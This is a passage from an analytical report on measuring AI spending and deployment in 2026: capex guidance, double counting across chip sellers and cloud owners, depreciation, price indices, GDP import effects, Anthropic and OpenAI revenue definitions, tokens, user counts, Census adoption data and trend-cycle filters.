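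The same problem affects wider totals. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* lists planned spending of $92.5 billion for Oracle, $85.6 billion for SpaceX, $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius, another neocloud. Adding these to the midpoints for the big four gives about $973 billion, but Oracle's figure covers the year to May 2027, so five months of it fall outside 2026. Leaving out the smaller spenders would be a worse mistake, because they make up a quarter of the total and include SpaceX, a frontier developer.

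Epoch AI's numbers are higher too, probably because they cover a different group of companies. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts hyperscaler capex at $156.1 billion in the first quarter, whereas Fitzgerald's growth rates and running total imply about $133 billion for his four companies. Epoch AI projected $770 billion for the full year, compared with $720 billion to $740 billion for the four companies. Given the probable difference in coverage, that gap is not good evidence that spending was falling short.

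Companies revise their spending guidance during the year. In January Meta expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, and by April it had raised this to $125 billion to $145 billion. It then raised the bottom of the range twice more. Across the four companies, guidance rose by around $90 billion between January and October, so the January figures would have been a poor basis for judging whether autumn spending was high or low.

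It's useful to subtract what a company has already spent from what it says it will spend. Rijo (2026) points out in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. That would be 23% to 42% more than in the third quarter, which was already a record. Amazon, by contrast, expects about $220 billion of cash capex and had spent $175.7 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $44 billion. If Amazon keeps to its guidance, its quarterly spending will fall by roughly 40%, a drop that investors could already have calculated in October. But Amazon may be more likely to exceed its guidance.

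The four companies' combined guidance leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with $210 billion in the third. Their total capex could therefore stay flat for a quarter without any company cutting its plans.

Companies can also spend less than forecast for reasons unrelated to demand, and spending totals alone don't show whether a building was delayed or cancelled. According to ynet, analysts expected Microsoft to spend $50.7 billion in the third quarter, and it spent $45.2 billion. Microsoft also cut its guidance for the year by $5 billion, saying other companies had been late in delivering capacity to it. Such a delay can lower Microsoft's capex only if the figure includes some leased capacity.

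### Capex that has little to do with AI

Amazon also sells groceries and delivers parcels. In *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, D'Innocenzio (2026) notes that its $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter capex. Fitzgerald gives this share as over 73%, but his dollar figures work out to 65%. AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases, so 65% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the AI share, unless much of Amazon's AI spending falls outside AWS.

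Alphabet says that the vast majority of its capex goes on technical infrastructure. In the third quarter, about 65% of that went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. In July, S&P Global reported that about 60% of planned spending would go to servers and 40% to data centres and networking. The two splits can't be compared because networking is grouped with servers in one and with data centres in the other, so the five-point difference isn't evidence that the share spent on servers grew.

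The split affects how soon spending adds computing power. A company can usually switch on new servers within months of buying them, but a new data centre adds no computing power until it is finished and filled with chips. When a company begins a wave of construction, its capex therefore rises long before its capacity does. After the wave ends, capacity can keep growing while total capex falls, because the company can still fit out the finished buildings.

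None of the four companies separates AI servers from other servers in these figures, and much of the work AI servers do is not frontier activity. Estimating how much of total capex supports frontier activity therefore requires several deductions, and outsiders know less about the size of each one than about the one before it.

### One set of chips in several companies' accounts

Suppose Nvidia sells $40 billion of chips to a cloud company, which rents them to a developer under a five-year contract worth $60 billion. News reports could mention $40 billion of Nvidia revenue, $40 billion of capex and a $60 billion computing deal. Adding these figures gives $140 billion of "AI investment", although only $40 billion of chips were sold.

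This is harder to avoid with real companies because many of them have more than one role. Amazon's latest list of new AWS customers includes OpenAI, as well as Meta and Oracle, which are large builders of data centres themselves. Google designs chips, owns a cloud and develops frontier models. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, reports that more than 100 significant Google Cloud customers, including Anthropic and Apple, run AI on its TPUs. Google now sells TPU systems as well as renting them out. The chips it stockpiles for sale are inventory, not capex, as IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) explains. They become capex only when a customer buys them.

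Counting everything at one point in the chain avoids this problem. Counting at the chip sellers works well for computing power, provided the count includes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Counting at the owners works well for total investment, including buildings. Tenants' commitments help show who will use the capacity, but they should never be added to either count.

An owner count also has a gap, because some owners are not technology companies. For example, lenders are financing a company to buy TPU racks for Anthropic. Its purchases won't appear in any hyperscaler's capex, so a table like the one above would miss them.

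### The short life of chips

Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, and its data centres seven to 40 years. Capex includes spending that only replaces worn-out equipment, so the same total can add a lot of capacity or none.

If prices stay constant, a company that spends $100 million every year on chips that last exactly six years adds $100 million a year to its stock for the first six years. From the seventh year on, each purchase only replaces retired chips, so the stock stays at $600 million and capacity stops growing even though capex hasn't changed. In 2026 replacement is a small part of spending because companies bought so few AI chips in 2020. If spending levelled off at today's amounts, replacement would absorb most of it by the early 2030s.

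The six years are an accounting assumption, and a chip may lose its economic value sooner. Epoch AI puts the improvement in chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 11 over six years. An owner with limited electricity might scrap a working chip after four years to make room for a much better one. But while computing power is scarce, old chips can stay profitable for longer than planned. Outsiders have little information about how many chips owners retire each year.

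### A worked estimate from Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter. Taking 65% of that gives about $33 billion for servers and networking equipment, which is slightly too high because the 65% applies only to spending on technical infrastructure. Alphabet doesn't publish the AI share, but if it is 80%, about $27 billion of this went to AI.

The answer then depends on the price of a chip. Epoch AI's median estimate for a TPU v7 is $12,000, or about $5,200 per H100-equivalent. If the rest of the server and the network double that cost, $27 billion buys about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. At $28,000 per H100-equivalent, a typical cost for an H100 itself in 2024, it buys just under a million.

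A capex figure accurate to within a few per cent gives a capacity estimate that is uncertain by a factor of two or three. Estimates of how capacity changes from one quarter to the next are more reliable than estimates of its level, as long as the split of spending between chips, buildings and other items stays about the same. The chip counts in the previous section are a better source for the level.

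### When computer prices rise

Part of any rise in spending can be a rise in prices. The US national accounts separate the two, and the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 had an unusual result. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% after adjustment for prices, as reported in Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Prices for this equipment rose at a 13.1% rate, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, after falling for decades until the AI boom. Spending in dollars combines the two:

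1.374 × 1.131 = 1.554

Nominal investment therefore grew at an annual rate of about 55%.

An annual rate is how much investment would grow in a year if the quarter's growth continued for four quarters. Over the three months, real investment actually rose about 8% and prices rose about 3%, so investment in dollars rose nearly 12%. One unusual quarter can produce a very high annual rate, so it's risky to compare the 55% with a company's growth over a full year.

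These are also first estimates. The government published its second estimates in late November, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that they revised AI-related investment upward, so the 55% may be somewhat low. But the revision covers software as well as computers, so it doesn't show how much of the change was in computers or in their prices.

Computer prices are rising in official statistics, even though Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. This is partly because the official category includes laptops, storage and ordinary servers, while Epoch AI looks only at AI chips. A memory shortage, for instance, would make nearly every kind of computer more expensive.

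The two measures also treat new chip models differently. Suppose a chip's price rises from $30,000 to $33,000, while a new chip that does three times as much work goes on sale for $50,000. A price index that follows the old chip rises by 10%. A buyer who switches pays about $16,700 for the amount of work that used to cost $30,000, and so gets 80% more performance per dollar. Official statisticians adjust for quality when a new model replaces an old one, but their adjustment may not match the gain in AI arithmetic. Epoch AI's figure includes the full gain as soon as buyers switch.

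The periods also differ. Epoch AI's 49% is an average of uneven gains since 2023. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. In a single quarter between chip generations, it could easily stay flat, or fall if shortages pushed prices up. The official figures are a good reason to suspect that the gain in late 2026 is below the average, but we can't tell from them by how much.

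Official computer prices are therefore unsuitable for converting AI spending into computing power, because they wrongly imply that a dollar buys less computing each year. They still show that a small increase in capex may not mean more equipment. Amazon's 10% increase in guidance in July was smaller than one year of price rises at the third quarter's rate, so the company could in principle have been paying more for the same equipment.

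### Splitting compute growth into money and better chips

The computing power that buyers get equals the money they spend multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Dividing this by 1.49, the yearly growth factor in computing power per dollar, implies that spending on chips grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra spending accounts for about 57% of the growth and better chips for the other 43%.

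The periods don't match exactly, because the 2.5 covers growth since 2024 and the 1.49 covers growth since 2023. If price-performance grew by 40% a year during the shorter period, spending grew by a factor of 1.8, and if it grew by 60%, spending grew by a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI measures price-performance in constant 2025 dollars, so the 1.7 is spending growth adjusted for inflation, and growth without that adjustment would be slightly higher.

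Company accounts provide a rough check. Epoch AI reports that hyperscaler capex quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and early 2026, or grew about 1.6 times a year. If AI chips are taking a growing share of capex, total capex should grow more slowly than chip spending, so this rate is consistent with chip spending growing 1.7 times a year. The 84% growth to the third quarter of 2026 is faster than either rate. Spending may have sped up, but construction and higher prices could also explain part of the faster growth.

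The identity also implies that spending on chips could fall by a third in a year (1 / 1.49 = 0.67) before the computing power sold each year stopped growing. Even then, the installed stock would keep rising.

This assumes that price-performance would keep improving during a slump, which isn't guaranteed. Much of the gain comes when buyers switch to a new generation of chips, and buyers who are short of money might keep their old ones. But chipmakers with unsold stock might cut prices, so each dollar would buy more than the trend implies. The identity always holds, but its two parts can affect each other.

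### AI investment in the GDP figures

Estimates of how much AI adds to US economic growth range from almost nothing to most of it. A good deal of the disagreement comes from imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it as:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company imports a $1 million server, investment and imports both go up by $1 million. GDP doesn't change, because nobody in the United States made the server. An analyst who counts only the investment will overstate AI's contribution to GDP growth by $1 million.

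Econbrowser calculates that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The second estimate raised both amounts. On this accounting, the net direct contribution of AI equipment to the quarter's 3.4% growth rate was close to zero, even though business investment grew at a 12.7% rate, mainly because of AI.

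The estimate also depends on which categories are counted. Econbrowser's calculation leaves out data centre and power station construction, where more of the work is domestic, so it probably understates AI's contribution. But it also includes all software and computers, many of which have nothing to do with AI, and this pushes the estimate up.

Some published figures contain more basic errors. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers put spending on data centres, power facilities and other AI equipment at roughly 20% of US GDP over the preceding year. US GDP is over $30 trillion, so this would mean more than $6 trillion, yet the same article puts the hyperscalers' 2026 spending at about $800 billion. The researchers almost certainly meant 20% of the *growth* in GDP, which would be half a percentage point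 if the economy grew by 2.5%. CBS News doesn't name the researchers or their study, so it would be unwise to quote the figure in either form without finding the original.

If the 20% is a share of growth, it is not far from an estimate by the consultancy Capital Economics, also in the CBS News article, that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025. The firm also calculates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would reduce growth by only about 0.1 points. A tenth of $800 billion is about 0.25% of GDP, so the firm must be assuming that much of the fall would affect foreign suppliers or projects outside the United States.

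These accounting figures don't show what would have happened without the AI boom, when some of the builders and money would have gone to other projects. The National Memo points out that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, partly because companies can't find construction workers. This would make AI's true contribution smaller than the accounts indicate. Rising share prices add to AI's contribution, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Capital Economics estimates that this effect is adding about half a percentage point to growth in 2026, more than it estimates for AI investment itself.

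## Measuring deployment: revenue, users, tokens and adoption by firms

Deployment figures measure how many customers AI companies have, how much those customers pay and how much they use the models. Their payments are meant to cover the investment in AI. Some figures come from accounts that follow strict rules, while others come from a chief executive's remark to investors or from an unnamed person who has seen the company's internal numbers.

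| Measure | What it counts | Who reports it, and how often | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate | Recent sales scaled up to a year | Developers and unnamed sources, irregularly | Turns one good month into a good year |
| Booked revenue | Sales during a past quarter or year | Listed companies, quarterly | Companies count sales through partners differently |
| Cloud revenue | Sales of rented computing and related services | Cloud companies and research firms, quarterly | Includes ordinary computing and some chip sales |
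| Tokens | Pieces of text that models read and write | Companies, when they choose | Grows when tasks get longer |
| Users | People who used a product at least once in a period | Companies, when they choose | Counts light and heavy users equally |
| Firm adoption | Share of firms that say they use AI | US Census Bureau, every two weeks | Depends on the wording of the question |

### Five annual revenues for one company

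In November 2026, there were five correct figures for Anthropic's annual revenue, each based on a different period or method. Revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). For the twelve months to September 2026 it was about $35 billion, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year when multiplied by four. The run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

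The numbers are so far apart because sales were growing so fast. If a company's sales never changed, every method would give the same answer.

Anthropic defines its run rate in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) gives the definition:

run rate = 13 × usage fees for the past 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

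Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days. Each period contains every day of the week four times, so the result doesn't depend on how many working days fall in a calendar month. But a single unusual order of $100 million would add $1.3 billion to the run rate. Some observers claim that customers use Claude less in the third quarter, in which case part of October's 14% rise was seasonal.

Annualized third-quarter revenue from the accounts is $68 billion, which is consistent with the reported run rates of $65 billion for July and $71 billion for the end of September.

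Run rates are useful because they can come out sooner than quarterly accounts. Anthropic's revenue grew nearly two and a half times in the second quarter but only 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raised the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products was nearing saturation. The October run rate is evidence against this, though only from one month, and it came out months before any fourth-quarter accounts could.

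Outside auditors check the annual accounts in a US prospectus. The quarterly accounts are normally unaudited, but they follow the same accounting rules, and investors can sue over serious errors. None of these safeguards apply to a run rate that an unnamed source gives a reporter.

### Sales through partners

Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense, which is called *gross* reporting. Recording only its own share as revenue would be *net* reporting. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

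In 2025 Anthropic sold $2.16 billion through cloud partners and paid them about $351 million, or 16% of those sales. Subtracting these fees would lower its revenue for the year by about 8%.

The fees appear to have grown much faster than sales since then. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, about $7.8 billion, came through the cloud companies. Fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, or roughly 35 cents per dollar of that revenue. The true rate for the cloud companies may be lower, because the fees include payments to other partners. Subtracting $2.7 billion from half-year revenue of $16.3 billion lowers it by 17%, so Anthropic's gross revenue has grown faster than what it keeps after these fees.

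### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

On 29 September 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). In early December, the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion for the end of November (republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). Side by side, these figures look like a 29% fall in two months.

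The apparent fall came from the two headlines using different definitions of revenue. On OpenAI's own definition, revenue was flat. On 8 October, Mills corrected the earlier report, explaining that OpenAI's own figure for September was $50 billion and that the $70 billion was an attempt to restate it using Anthropic's method. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) gives the same explanation, citing its own source. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said publicly that the company had ended the third quarter with close to $50 billion.

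The Financial Times traced the origin of the larger number, according to Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026). Investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upward to compare it with Anthropic's, which produced a figure of $40 billion in August. OpenAI then told investors that revenue had grown by more than 70%. A 70% increase would bring $40 billion to $68 billion, the figure CNBC had reported according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

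This calculation may count some growth twice. The 70% was growth since the beginning of July, so if the $40 billion already included some of it, multiplying by 1.7 made the $70 billion too high even as a gross figure. It isn't clear who is responsible for any error, because Reuters reports that OpenAI itself had indicated the higher number to investors at a separate event.

It's also hard to see how fees like Anthropic's could account for a $20 billion gap. If partners kept 16 cents of each dollar and OpenAI recorded the other 84, the gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, far more than OpenAI's total. Partners may keep a much larger share of OpenAI's sales. If they kept 80 cents of each dollar, $25 billion of partner sales would account for the gap. Or OpenAI may leave out some of these sales, which is how Reuters describes OpenAI's method.

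In a separate $70 billion figure, OpenAI projected in early October that its annualised revenue would reach at least that much by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026).

| Figure | Date it describes | What it is | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost $70bn | September 2026 | Estimate using Anthropic's method | Mills |
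| Close to $50bn | End of September 2026 | OpenAI's own measure | Mills, Reuters |
| At least $70bn | End of December 2026 | Forecast | Infobae |
| $50bn | End of November 2026 | OpenAI's own measure | Hindustan Times |

The forecast is consistent with the Journal's other claim, that November revenue was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. Steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would reach about $63 billion after two months, and $50 billion is about 20% less than that.

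Booked revenue also supports the lower figure. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. If its run rate grew 70% in the third quarter to $50 billion, it began July at about $29 billion, a plausible rise from the second quarter. Third-quarter revenue would then be around $10 billion, and fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion if the run rate stayed at $50 billion. With $5 billion to $6.7 billion for the first quarter, the year's total would be $34 billion to $36 billion. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI expects $35 billion.

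The claim that revenue was flat in October and November is less certain, because it comes from unnamed sources and the figures are rounded. Growth from $48.5 billion to $50.4 billion could be described the same way. But OpenAI is very unlikely to have grown at close to the 12% a month it had planned.

Several news organisations reported nearly $70 billion in September, some citing their own sources. This was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because those sources were probably all repeating the same adjusted number. Small differences in wording also changed the meaning. Mills wrote that OpenAI *added* more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, while CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*, which carries a Reuters report, says that OpenAI *generated* more. A company can generate more revenue than in the whole of the previous year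 without having added more, and vice versa.

### Money that circulates

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $23 billion. Both companies also sell computing power to Anthropic and resell Claude, so money they invest can come back to them as cloud revenue.

Revenue totals double-count money, as investment totals do. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon. Anthropic records $100, and Amazon keeps a fee of perhaps $16. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or about $55 for every $100 of revenue. If it spends that $55 at Amazon, the two companies together report $171 of revenue, although the customer paid only $100.

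For OpenAI, the amounts are large enough to affect how we read its suppliers' results. Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of the company, received $10 billion of revenue from it in the September quarter, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). On the estimate above, all of OpenAI's customers together paid it about the same amount that quarter. OpenAI also has staff and other suppliers to pay, so investors must have covered a good part of its spending. Microsoft's revenue is real, since it supplied the computing, but it is poor evidence that people outside the industry want to pay for AI.

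Some of Anthropic's customers may also be rival developers. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), this probably includes laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that share would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Any revenue from such laboratories looks like deployment in the accounts, but it pays for an input to another company's training.

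### Cloud revenue

Cloud companies report revenue every quarter. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Synergy that the sector took in $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Growth sped up for the twelfth quarter in a row.

| | Q3 2026 revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sector | $167.7bn | 55% |
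| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0bn | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2bn | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | 103% |

Synergy classes only about a third of the market, or $56 billion, as AI-specific services. The other $112 billion is more than the entire market a year earlier ($108 billion), so the rest of the market must have grown as well. If AI-specific services made up 20% of the market a year earlier, for example, the rest grew by 29%. AI may have caused some of that growth too, because a company that builds an AI product also needs ordinary storage and databases.

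Google Cloud's 103% growth includes sales of TPU systems to other data-centre operators, which belong with the investment figures. Alphabet called these sales "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth" but did not give an amount. Google Cloud's revenue a year earlier was $15.2 billion, so every additional $1.5 billion of TPU sales adds about ten percentage points to its growth. If TPU sales rose by $3 billion, the rest of the business grew by 83%.

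Part of cloud revenue comes from training. If all of the $10 billion OpenAI spent went to Azure, it made up 30% of Azure's revenue, and some of it presumably paid for training and research. The sector total may also count some computing twice. Synergy now ranks OpenAI and Anthropic as cloud providers because they sell access to their models, but they run many of those models on machines rented from other companies counted in the same total.

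Cloud revenue also depends on supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers use new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it (IT Masters Mag, 2026). While this lasts, cloud revenue rises when data centres open, and a weak quarter could reflect a delayed opening rather than weak demand.

### Tokens

Token counts measure use more directly than revenue does. Google's models now process almost 32 billion tokens a minute for customers using its API, 40% more than in the previous quarter and over four times as many as a year earlier.

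Tokens can multiply without any new customers. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, and agents use far more. Suppose an agent completes a task in 50 steps, adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each step, and reads the whole record every time:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens

A short question and answer in a chat might use 600 tokens. An agent that takes 50 steps to complete a task can use about 2.5 million, roughly as many as 4,000 such chats. Doubling the steps to 100 quadruples the total to about 10 million, because the agent rereads earlier text at each step. Developers can store the results of earlier reading, which makes the repeated tokens much cheaper to process, but a published count may still include all of them.

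More tokens don't mean proportionally more computing or spending. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, spending by the 500 largest US companies rose almost sevenfold in a year while tokens rose almost 17-fold. If both figures covered the same customers, spending per token would have fallen by about 59%, but the token figure may cover everyone who uses Bedrock. A fall of this size could come from price cuts, a switch to smaller models, or a larger share of cheap repeated tokens.

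Token use is also very concentrated. Google says about 75 customers each processed at least 10 trillion tokens in the past year. If a few of them redesigned their software to send shorter texts, total token use could fall with no drop in the work done.

### Users

Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users. What such a figure means depends on the period it covers, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week. It also depends on whether the company counts people or accounts, and whether it includes people who encounter an AI feature inside another product.

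Even a careful count of weekly users doesn't measure how much people use a product. If a hundred people go from using a chatbot once a week to using it every day, the count stays at a hundred while use rises sevenfold. The count can also rise while total use falls, if many people try a product and the heaviest users leave. Products with a billion users eventually run out of new people to reach, so their user growth is likely to slow even when demand is strong.

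User counts are an especially poor measure of business demand. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each spent at least $10 million in the year to September, or at least $2.5 billion in total. Even if each had thousands of employees using Claude, those employees would barely change a user count in the hundreds of millions.

### Adoption by firms and the changed question

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey collects data on AI use from potential buyers rather than from the companies that sell it. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six groups, and a different group answers every two weeks. Consecutive results therefore come from different firms, so it's safer to compare results twelve weeks apart, when the same group answers again.

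Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. The bureau then changed the question to cover AI use in any business function. A bakery whose owner writes job advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. This change made the reported share of firms using AI jump, so a chart that joins the two series shows a surge in adoption that didn't happen.

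An analyst who needs one long series has to *splice* the two, which means putting them on the same basis. The best way is to ask both questions at the same time and compare the answers. Without such an overlap, the analyst has to guess what the old question would have shown after the change. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Two years before | Last result before the change | First result after |
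|---|---|---|---|
| Old question | 5% | 10% | 10.5% (projected) |
| New question | – | – | 17.5% |
| Old results × 1.67 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Old results + 7 points | 12% | 17% | 17.5% |

The raw figures rise by 7.5 percentage points, of which the analyst attributes 0.5 to adoption and 7 to the new wording. Multiplying the old results by 1.67 (17.5 / 10.5) preserves their growth rate, so adoption still doubles in the two years before the change. Adding 7 points to each old result preserves the change in percentage points, but adoption grows by only 42% over those two years. Multiplying makes sense if office uses of AI grew in proportion to its use in production, while adding makes sense if the number of firms with only office uses barely changed.

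Both methods assume that the old trend continued through the change, so neither can show whether adoption sped up or slowed down then. For most purposes it's better to leave the break in the chart and compare growth only within each series.

The headline share of firms using AI counts all firms equally, so a bank with 100,000 employees has no more weight than a bakery. It also counts a firm as a user whether one employee tried a chatbot once or agents handle half its work. The share could therefore stay flat for a year while spending on AI tripled.

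### Deployment and the frontier

Deployment figures lag behind research, so they can keep rising while frontier training is paused. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic's revenue could easily keep growing during the delay, as existing customers find more uses for the current models. In the first half of 2026, only 27% of its spending on computing went on serving paying customers, so revenue gives little direct evidence of what the other 73% was for.

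Revenue can also stay flat while a company is active at the frontier. OpenAI finished and released a new model, GPT-6.2, in the autumn, but its revenue did not grow. People familiar with the company blamed the model's lacklustre debut.

Revenue helps to pay for future frontier work, largely by attracting investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, nearly five times its third-quarter revenue, and buyers were paying for expected growth. OpenAI recently reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought, but it says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. It could lose up to $45 billion of cash in 2026, and at that rate the money would last almost three years. The money would run out sooner if payments on OpenAI's $750 billion of computing commitments grew faster than its revenue.

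## Separating trend, cycle and structural break

OpenAI's two months of flat revenue could be the start of a lasting slowdown, a temporary dip, or just rounding. Any slowdown in chip sales or capital spending raises the same question. Economists have methods for answering it, but they developed them on series such as US GDP, which has nearly 300 quarterly figures, while Epoch AI's series on AI chip sales has fewer than 20.

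### The model

Most methods start by taking the natural logarithm of the series and splitting it into four parts:

ln Y(t) = y(t) = trend + cycle + seasonal part + noise

On a logarithmic scale, a 20% shortfall is the same size whether sales are large or small. Distances are measured in log points. A rise of 0.10 log points is an increase of about 10.5%, and growth of 2.5× a year is 0.916 log points a year, or 0.229 a quarter.

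The seasonal part repeats every year, for example if companies rush to spend their budgets in December. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes it, but a change in growth then takes a year to show completely. Noise covers measurement error and accidents such as a late shipment.

A structural break can change the trend's level or its slope. If the level changes, sales jump or drop once and then grow at the old rate. A break in slope changes the growth rate. Forecasters care much more about slope, because a lower growth rate leaves sales further below the old trend every year.

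The equation has four unknown parts for every observed number, so the data can't determine them without extra assumptions. The methods below differ mainly in which assumptions they add.

### Fitting a straight line

The simplest assumption is that the growth rate never changes:

y(t) = a + b × t + e(t)

Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The yearly growth factor is then exp(4b). If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the uncertainty of the slope is:

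standard error of b = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date. With σ = 0.15, an estimate of 2.5× a year has a 95% range of about 2.2× to 2.8× after 12 quarters, and 2.4× to 2.6× after 20.

Fitting a straight trend line is the usual method for AI data because eight to twelve quarters are enough for a useful estimate. But the method assumes constant growth, so the fitted rate is not evidence that growth was constant. Deviations from the line are also easy to misread, especially if the data follow a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step. Hodrick (2020), in *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data*, repeats an old warning that removing a straight line from a random walk leaves what look like regular cycles, whose length depends on the length of the sample. An analyst who does this to five years of chip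 sales could easily find a cycle lasting a few years where none exists.

### The Hodrick-Prescott filter

The Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter allows the trend to bend but penalises bending. It chooses the trend values g(t) that minimise:

Σ[y(t) − g(t)]² + λ Σ{[g(t) − g(t−1)] − [g(t−1) − g(t−2)]}²

The left-hand sum grows when the trend strays from the data, and the right-hand sum grows when the trend's growth rate changes. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the trend equals the data and there is no cycle, while a very large λ makes the trend nearly a straight line.

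The standard value of λ for quarterly data is 1,600. Hodrick, who devised the filter with Edward Prescott, explains that they considered a 5% deviation from trend and a change of an eighth of a percentage point in quarterly growth to be moderately large for US output. The square root of λ is the ratio of the two, 5 / (1/8) = 40, which gives λ = 1,600. Their main results for the US economy changed little with values of 400 or 6,400.

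AI chip sales are far less smooth. Growth fell from about 0.45 log points a quarter in 2023 to about 0.23 afterwards. If 15% is a moderately large deviation from trend for this series and 5 percentage points is a moderately large change in quarterly growth, the same reasoning gives λ = (15/5)² = 9. With λ = 1,600, the filter treats most of any swing shorter than about ten years as cycle. With λ = 9, the cutoff is under three years. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether a slump was cyclical just because they chose different values of λ.

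The filter is least reliable at the end of the series, where people most want to use it. In the middle of the series, each trend value is a weighted average of data from roughly five years on either side. The latest quarter has no later data, so its own observation gets more than three times the usual weight in its trend value. As a result, part of a new slump appears as a lower trend, and later data often change the estimate.

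Hamilton (2017), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, applied the filter to US share prices. With the full series, the trend was smooth and the crash that began in 2007 looked temporary. With only the data available at each date, the trend followed prices down and up again, so the same moves looked permanent. He also found that the filter creates patterns in random walks that aren't in the original data. When he estimated the smoothing parameter λ from actual economic and financial series, it was close to 1.

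### Hamilton's regression

Hamilton's alternative, which he published in full in 2018, defines the cycle as the error in a two-year forecast. He argues that such forecasts go wrong mainly because of recessions and recoveries that nobody expected. For quarterly data, the forecast uses the four latest values:

y(t+8) = β₀ + β₁y(t) + β₂y(t−1) + β₃y(t−2) + β₄y(t−3) + v(t+8)

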